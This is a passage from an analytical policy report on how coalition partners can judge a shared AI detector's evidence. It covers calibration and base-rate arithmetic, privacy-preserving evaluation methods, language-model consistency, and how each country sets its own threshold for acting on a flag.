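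It is hard to establish what that phrase covers. According to *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (News, 2026), the selection drew on experience from military exercises and from NATO and national innovation activities, and allied countries and Ukraine had already deployed the systems. NATO also set aside €3.1 million for further testing. This evidence is probably better than a company's own demonstration, but it doesn't provide comparable scores. Members can buy from the catalogue without another tender, so a country could buy a system before the further testing is done.

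### From drones to intelligence assessments

Much of the badge's design would suit a shared AI system. Scoring each use case separately would discourage people from trusting a whole platform because one of its tools works well. Outside observers would help a receiving partner that doubts the supplier's honesty. The marketplace's scenarios are also usefully specific. Cazalet describes the convoy scenario as a column up to 300 metres long, moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour. An equivalent scenario for the truck detector would state the terrain, the sensor and the share of trucks that are launchers.

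The scoring would be much harder to transfer. At a range, everyone can see within minutes whether the interceptor hit the drone, but nobody may ever learn whether a truck photographed behind enemy lines was a launcher. Testers could park their own launchers among ordinary trucks and photograph them by satellite, though an enemy would hide its launchers more carefully. There is no obvious way to stage a test for a tool that judges whether an adversary intends to attack, or for one that proposes a course of action. Staff can't compare the results of the plan they chose with those of a plan they never tried.

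A score from one to ten would also hide which kind of error a detector makes, and C needs to know that. Two detectors could both earn a seven, one because it misses launchers and the other because it raises false alarms. The misses would put C's infantry in more danger, while the false alarms would waste more of its few drones' flights. Intelligence test results would need to list the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

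Secrecy would also make the tests harder to observe, because observers may need clearance to see the images in an intelligence test, whereas a drone test takes place in the open. Fixing the configuration would not be enough either, because a shared detector depends on feeds that A can restrict or replace, while a counter-drone system carries its own sensors. C's results could therefore get worse even if the model were exactly the one in the file.

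### What a receiving partner can do with the file

C doesn't have to choose between believing A completely and starting again. It could work through the file in this order:

1. Write down which decision the output will inform, and where. It is better to do this before reading the file, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust the use to fit the evidence.
2. Check that the file describes the version now running.
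3. Compare A's intended use and test conditions with C's own.
4. Look for both error rates, the number of cases behind them, and who ran the test.
5. Accept the file if all of this matches. If only part of it does, accept the system for named uses. Ask for more if the missing evidence probably exists and A could release it. Test again if the evidence doesn't exist, if A can't share it, or if a mistake would be too costly to risk on another country's word.

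Suppose A gives C the file from the table above, and version 3 is still running. C's sector is partly desert and partly wooded hills. C wants to use the flags to decide where to send its drones, and perhaps later to choose targets for strikes.

In A's test, one truck in ten was a launcher, and 67% of the flags were right. C's own intelligence suggests that launchers are rarer in its sector, perhaps 20 in every 1,000 trucks. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 18 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the 980 other trucks, so only 27% of the flags would be right. C therefore needs the two error rates and not just the 67% figure, which would be badly misleading in a sector where launchers are much rarer than in A's test.

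A flag that is right 27% of the time can still be worth following up with a drone. C would fly about four missions for every launcher it found, which may be far less flying than searching the whole desert would take. So C can accept the system for deciding where to send drones in the desert part of its sector. It should put that limit in writing, along with a warning that an unflagged truck may still be a launcher, because the detector would miss two of the 20.

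C shouldn't accept the file as proof that the detector works for strikes, because A tested it as a way of pointing analysts to trucks, and C has no analyst who can see the images. C could ask A to have an analyst check each flag before a strike and to tell C what the analyst concluded.

For the wooded hills, the file contains only a warning that the detector does badly there. C should ask for the forest results. If A has them but considers them too sensitive to share, C could ask A to run an agreed test in front of a cleared observer from C. If A never tested there, C would have to run its own test and ignore the detector's flags in the hills until it has the results.

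## Testing the system on national data

A's file covers trucks in open desert, but C must also watch wooded hills. To learn how well the detector works there, someone has to run it on trucks in those hills that C has already identified by other means. This test requires national data, which is often what countries are least willing to hand over. The evidence on how to run such tests comes almost entirely from civilian work, mainly in medicine and commercial AI.

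### Why a good result may not carry over

Barclay, Preece and colleagues pointed out in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) that coalition partners often operate in different areas and therefore collect different data. A detector trained on A's data may fail in C's sector, a problem CSET calls context shift.

Conditions in C's sector could differ from those in A's desert. In the hills, trees may hide half of each truck. C's drones film from the side, while A's satellite takes radar images from above. The enemy facing C may disguise its launchers as timber lorries, or park decoys for the satellite to detect. Launchers may also be rarer there.

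Terrain, sensors and enemy tricks change the detector's error rates, and only new test cases can show by how much. A change in the base rate is easier to deal with. It can change the probability that a flag is correct even when both error rates stay the same, but arithmetic can correct for it.

### The same flag where launchers are rare

In A's test, one truck in ten was a launcher and 67% of flags were right. In a quieter sector where one truck in a hundred is a launcher, the same detector would flag 9 of the 10 launchers among 1,000 trucks, but also about 50 of the other 990 trucks, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

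Odds make this calculation quicker. In A's test there was one launcher for every nine other trucks, so the odds were 1 to 9. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a launcher as another truck (90% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. That gives odds of 18 to 9, or a 67% chance that the flagged truck is a launcher. In the quiet sector the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 18 to 99, or a 15% chance.

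The same method adjusts a probability that the system states:

*new odds = stated odds × (odds of a launcher in the new sector ÷ odds of a launcher in the old one)*

If the share of launchers drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, correcting for the change means dividing the stated odds by 11. A stated 99% becomes 90%, a stated 90% becomes 45%, and a stated 50% becomes 8%.

The adjustment works only if the stated probability was calibrated in the old sector. If the system prints "90%" where 67% would be right, as in the earlier example, the formula gives 45% when the true figure is 15%. The adjustment also assumes that launchers look the same to the detector in both sectors, and that ordinary trucks do too. That may be reasonable if both sectors are desert, but not if one is desert and the other is forest.

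C may not know its base rate very well. If its analysts can say only that between one truck in 200 and one in 50 is a launcher, then between 8% and 27% of flags are correct. They should report that range instead of picking a number in the middle.

C can use the share of trucks flagged as a rough check on how many are launchers. The detector would flag 5% of trucks if none were launchers and 90% if all were. If it flags 7%, about 2.4% of the trucks are launchers, since (7 − 5) / (90 − 5) ≈ 0.024. But if the false alarm rate in C's sector is actually 6%, the estimate drops to 1.2%, so C shouldn't rely on it alone.

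Base rates can rise too. Before an offensive, the enemy might bring in launchers until they make up half the trucks on a road. A flag would then be right 95% of the time, but nearly one in ten *unflagged* trucks would be a launcher, compared with about one in 87 in A's test. A partner that had learned to treat unflagged trucks as safe would be in much more danger than before.

### Checking the stated probabilities

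C can use a reliability table to check whether the system's stated probabilities are calibrated. To make one, C groups its cases by the probability the system gave and counts how many in each group proved true.

Suppose A improves the detector so that it prints a separate probability for every truck, and these are well calibrated on A's own data. C's drones then inspect 1,000 trucks in C's desert:

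| Stated probability | Trucks inspected | Launchers among them | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 50% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 10% | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |

In every row, the detector overstates the chance of a launcher, and the actual odds are about a quarter of the stated odds. A lower base rate would produce this pattern. Launchers made up 26 of the 1,000 trucks here and 100 of the 1,000 in A's test, and that difference alone cuts the odds to about a quarter. C can keep using the detector by dividing the stated odds by four. If only the top row had been wrong, C should have suspected another cause, such as decoys.

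The Brier score summarizes such a table in one number. For each truck, C takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the truck was a launcher or 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so zero is perfect and lower is better. The detector scores 0.019 on C's trucks. Dividing the odds by four improves this to 0.015.

Brier scores are easy to misread when the target is rare. A detector that gave every truck a 0% probability of being a launcher would score 0.026 in C's sector, which looks excellent, but it would never find a launcher. The real detector would score about 0.038 on A's data, twice as bad as in C's sector, even though its probabilities are right for A and wrong for C. The score is worse only because A has more launchers, and therefore more cases that are hard to judge. C should compare Brier scores only on the same set of trucks, and always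 against the score from giving every truck the base rate (0.025 in C's sector).

A table of overall results can also hide poor calibration in some groups of cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally that calibration always depends on how the tester groups the cases. Suppose the system gives each of 100 trucks a 70% chance of being a launcher, and 70 of them are launchers, a perfect match. If 80 of those trucks were in desert and 64 of these were launchers, the true figure for desert is 80%. The other 20 were in forest, where only six were launchers, or 30%, so the system's estimate would badly mislead an officer there. C should therefore make a separate table for each kind of terrain, and for each sensor if it has enough cases.

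### How many cases are enough

National data seldom include enough cases, especially of launchers, to measure the detection rate precisely. If C tests the detector on 50 known launchers and it finds 45, the detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The true miss rate could be anywhere from one in 25 to one in five.

Partners can narrow the interval by pooling their results. If five partners each find 45 of 50 launchers, the pooled result is 225 of 250, and the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%. Precision grows with the square root of the number of cases, so using five times as many launchers cuts the interval's width by only a little more than half. To halve it again, the partners would need about 1,000 launchers, which is more than most coalitions are likely to have.

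Pooling works only if the cases are comparable. The total would also be 225 of 250 if four partners in desert each found 48 of 50 and a fifth partner, in forest, found 33. The detection rates would be 96% in desert and 66% in forest, so the pooled rate of 90% would be wrong for both. Joining would leave the fifth partner worse off, because the narrow interval would make a wrong number look precise. Partners should compare their separate results first and pool only those that roughly agree.

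The cases must also be independent. C would learn little more from fifty images of one launcher driving along a road than from a handful of them.

False alarms are easier to test, since every country has plenty of ordinary trucks, but a small test can be badly misleading. If the detector raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary trucks, the true false alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if one truck in a hundred is a launcher, only 23% of flags would be right, yet C might conclude from its test that flags are never wrong.

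Calibration tables need even more cases, because each row is a separate test that uses only some of them. In C's top row, 14 of the 20 trucks were launchers, which gives an interval from 48% to 85%. That rules out the stated 90%, but the true rate could still be 55% or 80%.

### Testing without handing over the images

Usually A won't release the model and C won't release its images. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy, and argues that current methods protect the evaluator's privacy particularly poorly. Keeping the test images private protects C's sources and also prevents A's developers from training the next version on them. A version trained on those images would score well on C's test without necessarily being any better in the hills.

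There are five main options, from the simplest to the most technical:

| Method | What it reveals | What partners must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only scores | C's counts of hits and errors | C's honesty and its way of testing | Usable now |
| Federated evaluation | The model, to C; C's counts, to A | C not to copy the model; the model's code not to leak images | Built for medical AI |
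| Trusted third party | The model and images, to the tester; a score, to everyone else | The tester's honesty and security | Familiar in civilian AI, slower with secrets |
| Secure enclave | A signed score | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Pilots |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the score passed a set level | The mathematics, the software and the choice of test images | Laboratory, very small models |

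C can share scores without receiving the model. C sends drones to the trucks the system flags, records which are launchers, and reports the totals. This shows how often the flags are right, but it reveals misses only if C also knows of launchers the system didn't flag.

Partners should exchange counts rather than percentages. If the system finds 9 of 10 launchers in one partner's data and 30 of 50 in another's, the two rates average 75%, but the system found 39 of 60 overall, or 65%. *FLAM* (2026) found no standard approach to evaluation across sites, and proposed measures that can be added across sites to give the same result as a single central test. For the Brier score, each partner can report the sum of squared errors and the number of trucks in its test.

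Federated evaluation makes the testing more uniform. A sends the model to C, and C runs it on its own images under an agreed procedure and sends back only the results. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* describes a platform that does this for medical data. The test runs without a network connection, which would suit a country that keeps its images on an isolated secret network. However, A may refuse to give C the model because of the risk to A's secret training images.

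Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) warned in *ZKP-FedEval* that sharing even a single accuracy figure may let others infer something about the data behind it. In a coalition, what the score openly states could be more sensitive than anything inferred from it. If C reports that the system found 33 of 50 launchers in forest, its partners learn that C has located 50 launchers there.

A third party could hold both the model and the images. Some independent testers of commercial AI already keep their questions private. One of them, Artificial Analysis (2026), now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. For intelligence images, the tester would need clearance from both countries, and C might have to ask every originator for permission to pass on its material. A single breach would expose both countries. A NATO body might be acceptable to all partners,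 but that would also make it an attractive target.

### Sealed computers and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing inside. A and C each load their material in encrypted form, and the test runs inside the enclave and outputs a score. The chip signs a record that ties the score to that exact model, test code and set of images. C can therefore check that A hasn't replaced the tested model with another.

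In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype worked, but the enclave produced only about two tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against 12 cents. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 59% for the full model on the graphics processor. A country that tested a compressed detector this way might underrate the uncompressed version it would use. Graphics processors that support enclaves should reduce both problems.

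The most awkward question is who keeps the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that enclaves are not secure by design against someone with physical access, so users must also trust whoever runs the data centre. That may be acceptable between two companies, but it is a serious weakness between intelligence services, which have the skill and the motive to open up a computer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips so that each party can choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model and the images.

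Enclaves have been tested outside the laboratory. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. It also reports that OpenMined has since run such a test on a company's private model. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on testing AI with sensitive data, and the results are meant to inform voluntary standards. None of these trials involved classified military data.

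Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the design by Commey and colleagues, each participant runs the model on its own data and proves that the model's average error is below an agreed limit. In tests on handwritten digits and smartphone movement data, each proof took half a second or less.

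However, their prototype proves only that a number is below the limit. It leaves out the hardest part, which is proving that the number came from running the model, so a dishonest partner could make one up. A full proof would have to cover every step of the model's calculation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. C would also learn less from a pass alone than from two error rates.

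Better cryptography can't fix a poor choice of images. If C tests only on desert images, or labels a crane as a launcher, an enclave will still sign the misleading score. For most coalitions, it makes sense to start with the simplest method, in which partners record which flags proved right and share the counts by terrain. Enclaves are better suited to cases where a mistake would do serious harm and neither side will release anything.

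All five methods test a finished model. Coalition researchers had earlier proposed federated training, in which partners build a model together. Barclay and colleagues imagined a coalition of the United States, Britain and a fictional country called Kish. Each country would train a model on its own data and share only the model, and the coalition would combine the models. Partners would not have to send large files over slow satellite links or reveal how sharp their cameras are.

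A jointly trained detector might well do better in C's forest, because it would have learned from C's images. But training exposes much more information than testing does. According to the MedPerf paper, test scores contain orders of magnitude less information than the model updates that partners exchange during training. C would also still have to test the finished model in its own sector, because a model that improves on average can get worse in one place.

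### Repeating and rewording questions to language models

A detector usually gives the same answer when it is run twice on the same image, but the language models that staffs use to summarise reports and answer questions about them often give different answers to the same input. Two officers from different countries may ask about the same bridge in slightly different words, get opposite answers, and each conclude that the other has misread the screen.

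*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of stability that C should test. Sampling stability is whether a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question exactly. Perturbation stability is whether the answer survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different wording. A coalition could reasonably add translation to these changes, because its officers won't all ask in English.

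Even the best models are less consistent than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary staff work. The drop is still a good reason not to judge a model by asking each question once.

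Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, models did especially badly at counting. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right, and all of them failed on the same 62%. An officer who asks a general-purpose model how many trucks are in a photograph should count them too. Asking a second company's model may not help much, since both can fail on the same picture.

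A separate problem is that a model may give a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that declines every question it can't answer correctly scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

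A model that knows more can still be riskier to rely on. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong, and declined the other 37. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Claude's score of 48 implies roughly 65 right, 17 wrong and 17 declined. Claude knew more of the answers, but when Carbon gave an answer it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Claude. An officer who can't check the answers may be better off with the model that declines more often.

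Newer models don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at a rate of 59% in November, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, although the newer model did better overall. Carbon likewise guessed more than Argon. Because NATO's Maven can run models from several companies, C should ask which model each tool uses.

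These were questions of general knowledge, so C needs its own test. Its staff could take 50 questions about reports they know well, including 20 that the reports don't answer, and ask each one four times in each of several wordings. The repeats measure consistency but don't increase the number of cases beyond 50. If a model makes up answers to 10 of the 20 unanswerable questions, the 95% interval for its guessing rate runs from about 30% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish a model like Argon from one like GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Astra from its predecessor.

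## Setting each partner's threshold for acting

Two partners who have tested a detector properly and agree on how often its flags are right can still disagree about whether to act on a flag, because they stand to lose different things if they are wrong. A partner's action threshold is the probability above which it will act. Decision theory and civilian machine learning provide a simple rule for setting this threshold. The evidence on how countries differ in their tolerance for error comes from real coalitions, but not from their use of shared AI.

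### Deriving the rule

Suppose a commander must either strike a flagged truck or leave it alone, and *p* is the probability that it is a launcher. Striking is a mistake if the truck is ordinary, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Leaving it alone is a mistake if it is a launcher. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, then:

- the expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) × *F*;
- the expected cost of leaving the truck alone is *p* × *M*.

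Striking is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

*strike when p > F ÷ (F + M)*

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put a monetary value on either. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

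The harm from a false alarm or a miss is how much worse the outcome is than if the partner had chosen correctly. A missile costs the same whether it hits a launcher or a timber lorry, so its price adds to the harm from a false alarm (firing at the lorry) and reduces the harm from a miss (not firing at the launcher).

The rule assumes that the probability is calibrated, that there are only two options, and that the partner can compare the harm each choice could cause. Any of these assumptions can fail in a coalition. The system may show a probability of 90% when the correct figure is 67%, the commander can often send a drone to look before deciding, and many people refuse to weigh one group's lives against another's.

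### Equal trust, opposite decisions

In A's test, a flag was right 67% of the time, a figure that depends on the base rate as well as the detector. Suppose the flagged truck is within range of A's main air base but not of C's troops. For A, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. C's government would struggle to stay in power after killing a civilian driver, so for C a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

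| | Partner A | Partner C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of a miss | 4 | 1 |
| Action threshold | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Expected cost of striking at 67% | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Expected cost of leaving it alone | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Better choice | Strike | Leave it alone |

Both partners correctly believe the flag is 67% likely to be right, so C's refusal does not come from distrust of the system. Training C's officers to trust the system more would do harm, because it could only work by making them overconfident.

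Following the rule also doesn't make a strike lawful. At a threshold of 20%, A could strike a group of trucks in which almost four in five were ordinary. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, so A's lawyers may well insist on a higher minimum.

### The trouble with a single alert setting

A system that shows only yes-or-no flags has already applied somebody's threshold. Suppose it examines 100 trucks and gives 20 of them a 95% chance of being a launcher, 30 a 67% chance and 50 a 30% chance, all calibrated. If each partner struck every truck the system flagged and no others, the expected costs would be:

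| The system flags trucks above | Cost to A | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 | 414 |
| 50% | 71 | 114 |
| 90% | 141 | 44 |
| Each partner's own threshold | 46 | 44 |

The columns use different units, so adding them would be meaningless. The 50% compromise is worse for each partner than its own threshold. With the setting at 20%, C would probably stop acting on flags altogether. That would reduce its loss from 414 to 54, but C would miss 19 launchers among the trucks rated at 95%, which it should have struck.

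Engineers have measured a similar loss. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) worked through a problem in which inspectors use sensor readings to decide on repairs. A cutoff borrowed from an earlier study led to an expected cost of €1.9 million, 34% more than the expected cost with a cutoff fitted to the problem.

If the system passes on probabilities, each partner can apply its own threshold, and software can still turn the result into a simple alert for a busy officer. C doesn't have to tell A its threshold, and A can produce a useful forecast without knowing what C stands to lose from a wrong decision. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that people who act on calibrated forecasts have "no regret", meaning roughly that over time they do no worse than if they had always taken the single action that turned out best.

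Testing also has to reflect the partners' different thresholds. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, showed that tuning forecasts to one measure, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for every user. A detector could score well overall but be unreliable around 90%, where C decides whether to act. Partners should therefore also work out how much harm the detector's errors would have caused each of them at its own threshold.

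### Rules for acting together

Partners need a joint rule when a strike depends on more than one of them, for example when A has the sensors and C has the aircraft.

The partners could agree to act only above the strictest partner's threshold, here 90%. C would never have to join a strike it thought too risky, but the coalition would not strike the truck rated 67%, and A's air base would bear the consequences of any real target left alone. Adding a member could raise the coalition's threshold but never lower it.

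Using the lead nation's threshold has the opposite effect. If A leads, the coalition strikes at anything above 20%, and the consequences of false alarms fall on people near the trucks and on the government whose aircraft dropped the bombs. The coalition against Islamic State worked somewhat like this. The United States and its Five Eyes partners selected targets and passed them to other countries to strike, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*.

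In March 2016, Dutch aircraft struck a university building in Mosul using American intelligence last updated seven weeks earlier. The fighters there had apparently left, and the strike killed seven civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the Dutch government acknowledged the deaths in 2026, apologised and offered compensation, while US Central Command still calls the allegation "non-credible". If a partner supplying intelligence doesn't recognise an error, that error gives it no reason to raise its threshold for acting.

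A national veto lets each country keep its own forces out of an operation. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* describes how every contingent in Afghanistan had an officer who held a "red card" and could refuse an operation on their government's behalf. If the other partners have the means to act without that country, they can go ahead and bear the risk of a false alarm. If they don't, the result is the same as under the strictest threshold, and the partner most exposed to the launcher bears the risk of a miss.

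Vetoes can also be slow enough for a launcher to get away. Canadian commanders in Kabul in 2004 sometimes waited 24 hours or more for an answer from Ottawa. In 2008, after a prison break, a French training team and its Afghan unit arrived about a day late because they needed permission from Paris.

A veto is not much use to a country that can't judge the target. When Dutch aircraft bombed Hawija in Iraq in 2015, killing at least 70 civilians, the Netherlands had a red card holder, an officer who could veto strikes. But according to Just Security, that officer had no Dutch military lawyer present, and the Dutch had neither their own intelligence nor a way to verify the American information. The mistake at Hawija concerned the harm around the target, not what the target was, but a partner that sees only an AI output such as "missile launcher, 90%" would be in much the same position.

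Partners can avoid many of these disputes by setting separate thresholds for watching, checking and striking. They might watch a truck once the probability that it is a launcher reaches 5%, send a drone at 25% and strike only above their national thresholds. A wasted flight does little harm, so A and C could agree to check the 67% truck. Suppose the drone's report shifts the odds tenfold in either direction, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. Either report would then bring A and C to the same decision without changing their thresholds. A report of a launcher would raise the odds from 2:1 to 20:1, or 95%, and both partners would strike. A report of an ordinary truck would lower the probability to 17%, and neither would strike.

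Whoever supplies the drones bears the burden of wasted flights, and A bears the risk that the launcher fires before the drone arrives. This rule is usually the best of the four when there is time to check, but the partners still need to agree in advance who may decide to strike when there isn't.

European air defence already mixes these rules. One country may let its pilots shoot down an intruder on radar readings, while another demands visual confirmation (Tidey, 2025, *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*). Visual confirmation amounts to a compulsory check, and UNITED24 Media named Italy and Spain among the countries that demand it. Sweden leaves the decision to the pilot. According to RFE/RL (2025), some governments let NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe or his subordinates decide, while others require approval from their own capital.

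Digi24's *Aliații NATO vor să îi ofere comandantului Forțelor aliate din Europa* reported that in June 2026 allies were expected to give NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, more freedom to move equipment and set alert levels. Those powers would get aircraft into position sooner, but they wouldn't determine how sure a pilot must be before firing.

### Why tolerance for error differs

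Some limits come from law and apply at any level of probability. Until May 2025, no law authorised Romania's military to shoot down intruding drones in peacetime. Germany's caveat in Afghanistan long prohibited lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent". Under that rule, German troops could not have struck a parked launcher even if they were certain what it was, so recording the caveat as a 99% threshold would have been a mistake.

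Other limits are harder to discover. NATO officers counted between 50 and 80 known restrictions in Afghanistan, but units also imposed "soft caveats" on themselves to avoid a political row at home. Software that replaced the spreadsheets CSET describes would still miss unwritten caveats.

Opinion polls may be a poor guide to a country's tolerance, since Saideman and Auerswald found no consistent link between public support for the Afghan mission and the caveats countries placed on their troops. Support averaged 21% in Poland, whose troops had few restrictions, and 38% in Germany, whose troops had many. The type of government was a better guide. Of the eight larger contributors that had coalition governments for at least part of the mission, seven had significant caveats, presumably because reluctant parties demanded conditions before agreeing to send troops.

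Individuals mattered too. Canada's restrictions loosened in 2005 after General Rick Hillier, who had been frustrated by tight rules in the Balkans, took over as chief of defence. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* describes public trust in AI as quite high in India and Turkey and quite low in Japan and among traditional NATO allies. The Afghan findings suggest that such polls predict thresholds poorly. A coalition would do better to ask who must approve each partner's use of force, and to ask again when that person changes.

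Saideman and Auerswald found no link between terrorism at home and caveats in Afghanistan, but danger at a country's own border may have a stronger effect. Russian drones had been crashing in Romania since 2023. On 29 May 2026 one hit a residential building in Galați and injured two people, and on 24 July a Romanian jet shot a drone down, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. The legal authority to shoot down drones was more than a year old by then, so the law alone can't explain the change. In Latvia, the government fell after stray Ukrainian drones crashed at an oil facility. A politician who has watched that happen is likely to treat a missed threat as more serious and so set a lower threshold for acting.

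The harm a false alarm can do also depends on the target. Grynkewich called shooting down an unmanned drone "a much easier decision", according to DroneXL (2026). A country may therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of target.

Allies can also disagree about how early to act. Poland wants NATO to consider intercepting Russian missiles over Ukraine if they appear to be heading for allied territory, while Germany fears a direct confrontation with Russia, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *NATO, tot mai divizată în privința răspunsului la provocările Rusiei*. Firing sooner means accepting a lower probability that the missile would have crossed the border. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that allies had no consensus on the matter (Anews, *NATO chief says no consensus on shooting down Russian drones*, 2026).

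### Whether anyone can put a price on lives

A partner that strikes only above 90% acts as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss, and at 95% the ratio is 19. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) calls a ratio worked out backwards in this way an "equivalent" cost. Many people object that no one can say how many missed launchers are as bad as killing one innocent driver, and that a formula which requires them to is indecent. The usual reply is that any threshold already implies an answer.

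Governments do make such comparisons. Before the Hawija strike, Dutch defence documents described the expected side effects as "not excessive given the expected military advantage", DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. The wording matches the legal test of proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military gain without assigning a number to either.

The reply is right about consistency but goes too far if it means that the ratio measures what a life is worth. A country may refuse to strike near a school because it thinks doing so is wrong at any probability, and inferring a ratio from that refusal would misrepresent its reason. The formula also doesn't determine whose losses count. Both partners could leave the truck's driver out of their costs and still calculate a threshold.

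A commander seldom needs an exact ratio. At a probability of 67%, the odds are 2 to 1, so the commander only has to judge whether a false alarm would be more than twice as bad as a miss. People who could never agree on an exact ratio may find that easy to judge. If they still disagree, they can try several ratios to see how much the disagreement matters, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) did with seven ratios in a study of how to allocate donated kidneys.

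### When the probability is doubtful

The same error in a probability can be harmless to one partner and dangerous to another. If the system reports 90% when the correct figure is 67%, A should strike either way. But 90% is C's threshold, and a report of 91% would lead C to carry out a strike it should refuse. Because the error doesn't change A's decision, A has little reason of its own to correct it, although A is the partner that can.

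C should start by estimating the range of plausible probabilities. If that range is 50% to 80%, and so entirely below C's threshold, C can leave the truck alone without narrowing the estimate. If the range includes the threshold, C gains more from checking further than from arguing about the number.

When there is no time to check, C's officers should use the average of the possible figures, weighted by how likely each one is, if they can judge those likelihoods. If the detector's flags are right either 50% or 84% of the time, and both figures are equally likely, each flag has a 67% chance of being right. C needs only that average for a single decision. The uncertainty matters more over a hundred flags, because if the lower figure is the true one, all hundred are less reliable.

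If C can't judge even that, it can compare the worst case for each choice. Suppose the system prints "92%" and C knows only that the true figure is within 15 points, so between 77% and 100%. At 77%, striking has an expected loss of 2.07 and leaving the truck alone 0.77, so striking would be worse by 1.30. At 100%, leaving it alone would be worse by 1.00. Because 1.30 is larger, C should hold back even though 92% is above its threshold. By this method, C needs a printed figure above 95% before it strikes.

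Doubt about a prediction can also justify a lower threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk, 4%, is just too low to justify treatment. If the prediction might be an underestimate, doctors may do better with a threshold of 3%. According to the paper, the right adjustment is hard to find because overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of harm.

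A probability can also go out of date. The seven-week gap before the Mosul strike was within the coalition's permitted limit, and the Dutch investigators recommended that future missions assess the time between the last intelligence update and the use of weapons. A truck can move in minutes, so the system should show when the image was taken next to the probability, and each partner should decide in advance how old a flag can be before it needs a new check.

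## Stating confidence so that every partner reads it the same way

C can compare A's assessment with its own 90% threshold only if it knows what probability A meant. Intelligence reports usually give probabilities in words, and official scales attach different numbers to the same word. AI systems add another difficulty, because a model can give a precise probability even for an image unlike any it was trained on. Most experiments on how people interpret statements of probability used intelligence analysts or civilians, outside any coalition. One British and American research programme did address coalitions, but it published more proposals than tests.

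### The same word with different numbers

In the United States, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the directive usually called ICD 203, sets out seven probability terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British equivalent, the "probability yardstick". A draft of *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine for intelligence procedures, has only five terms.

| United States | Britain | NATO |
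|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | No separate term |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
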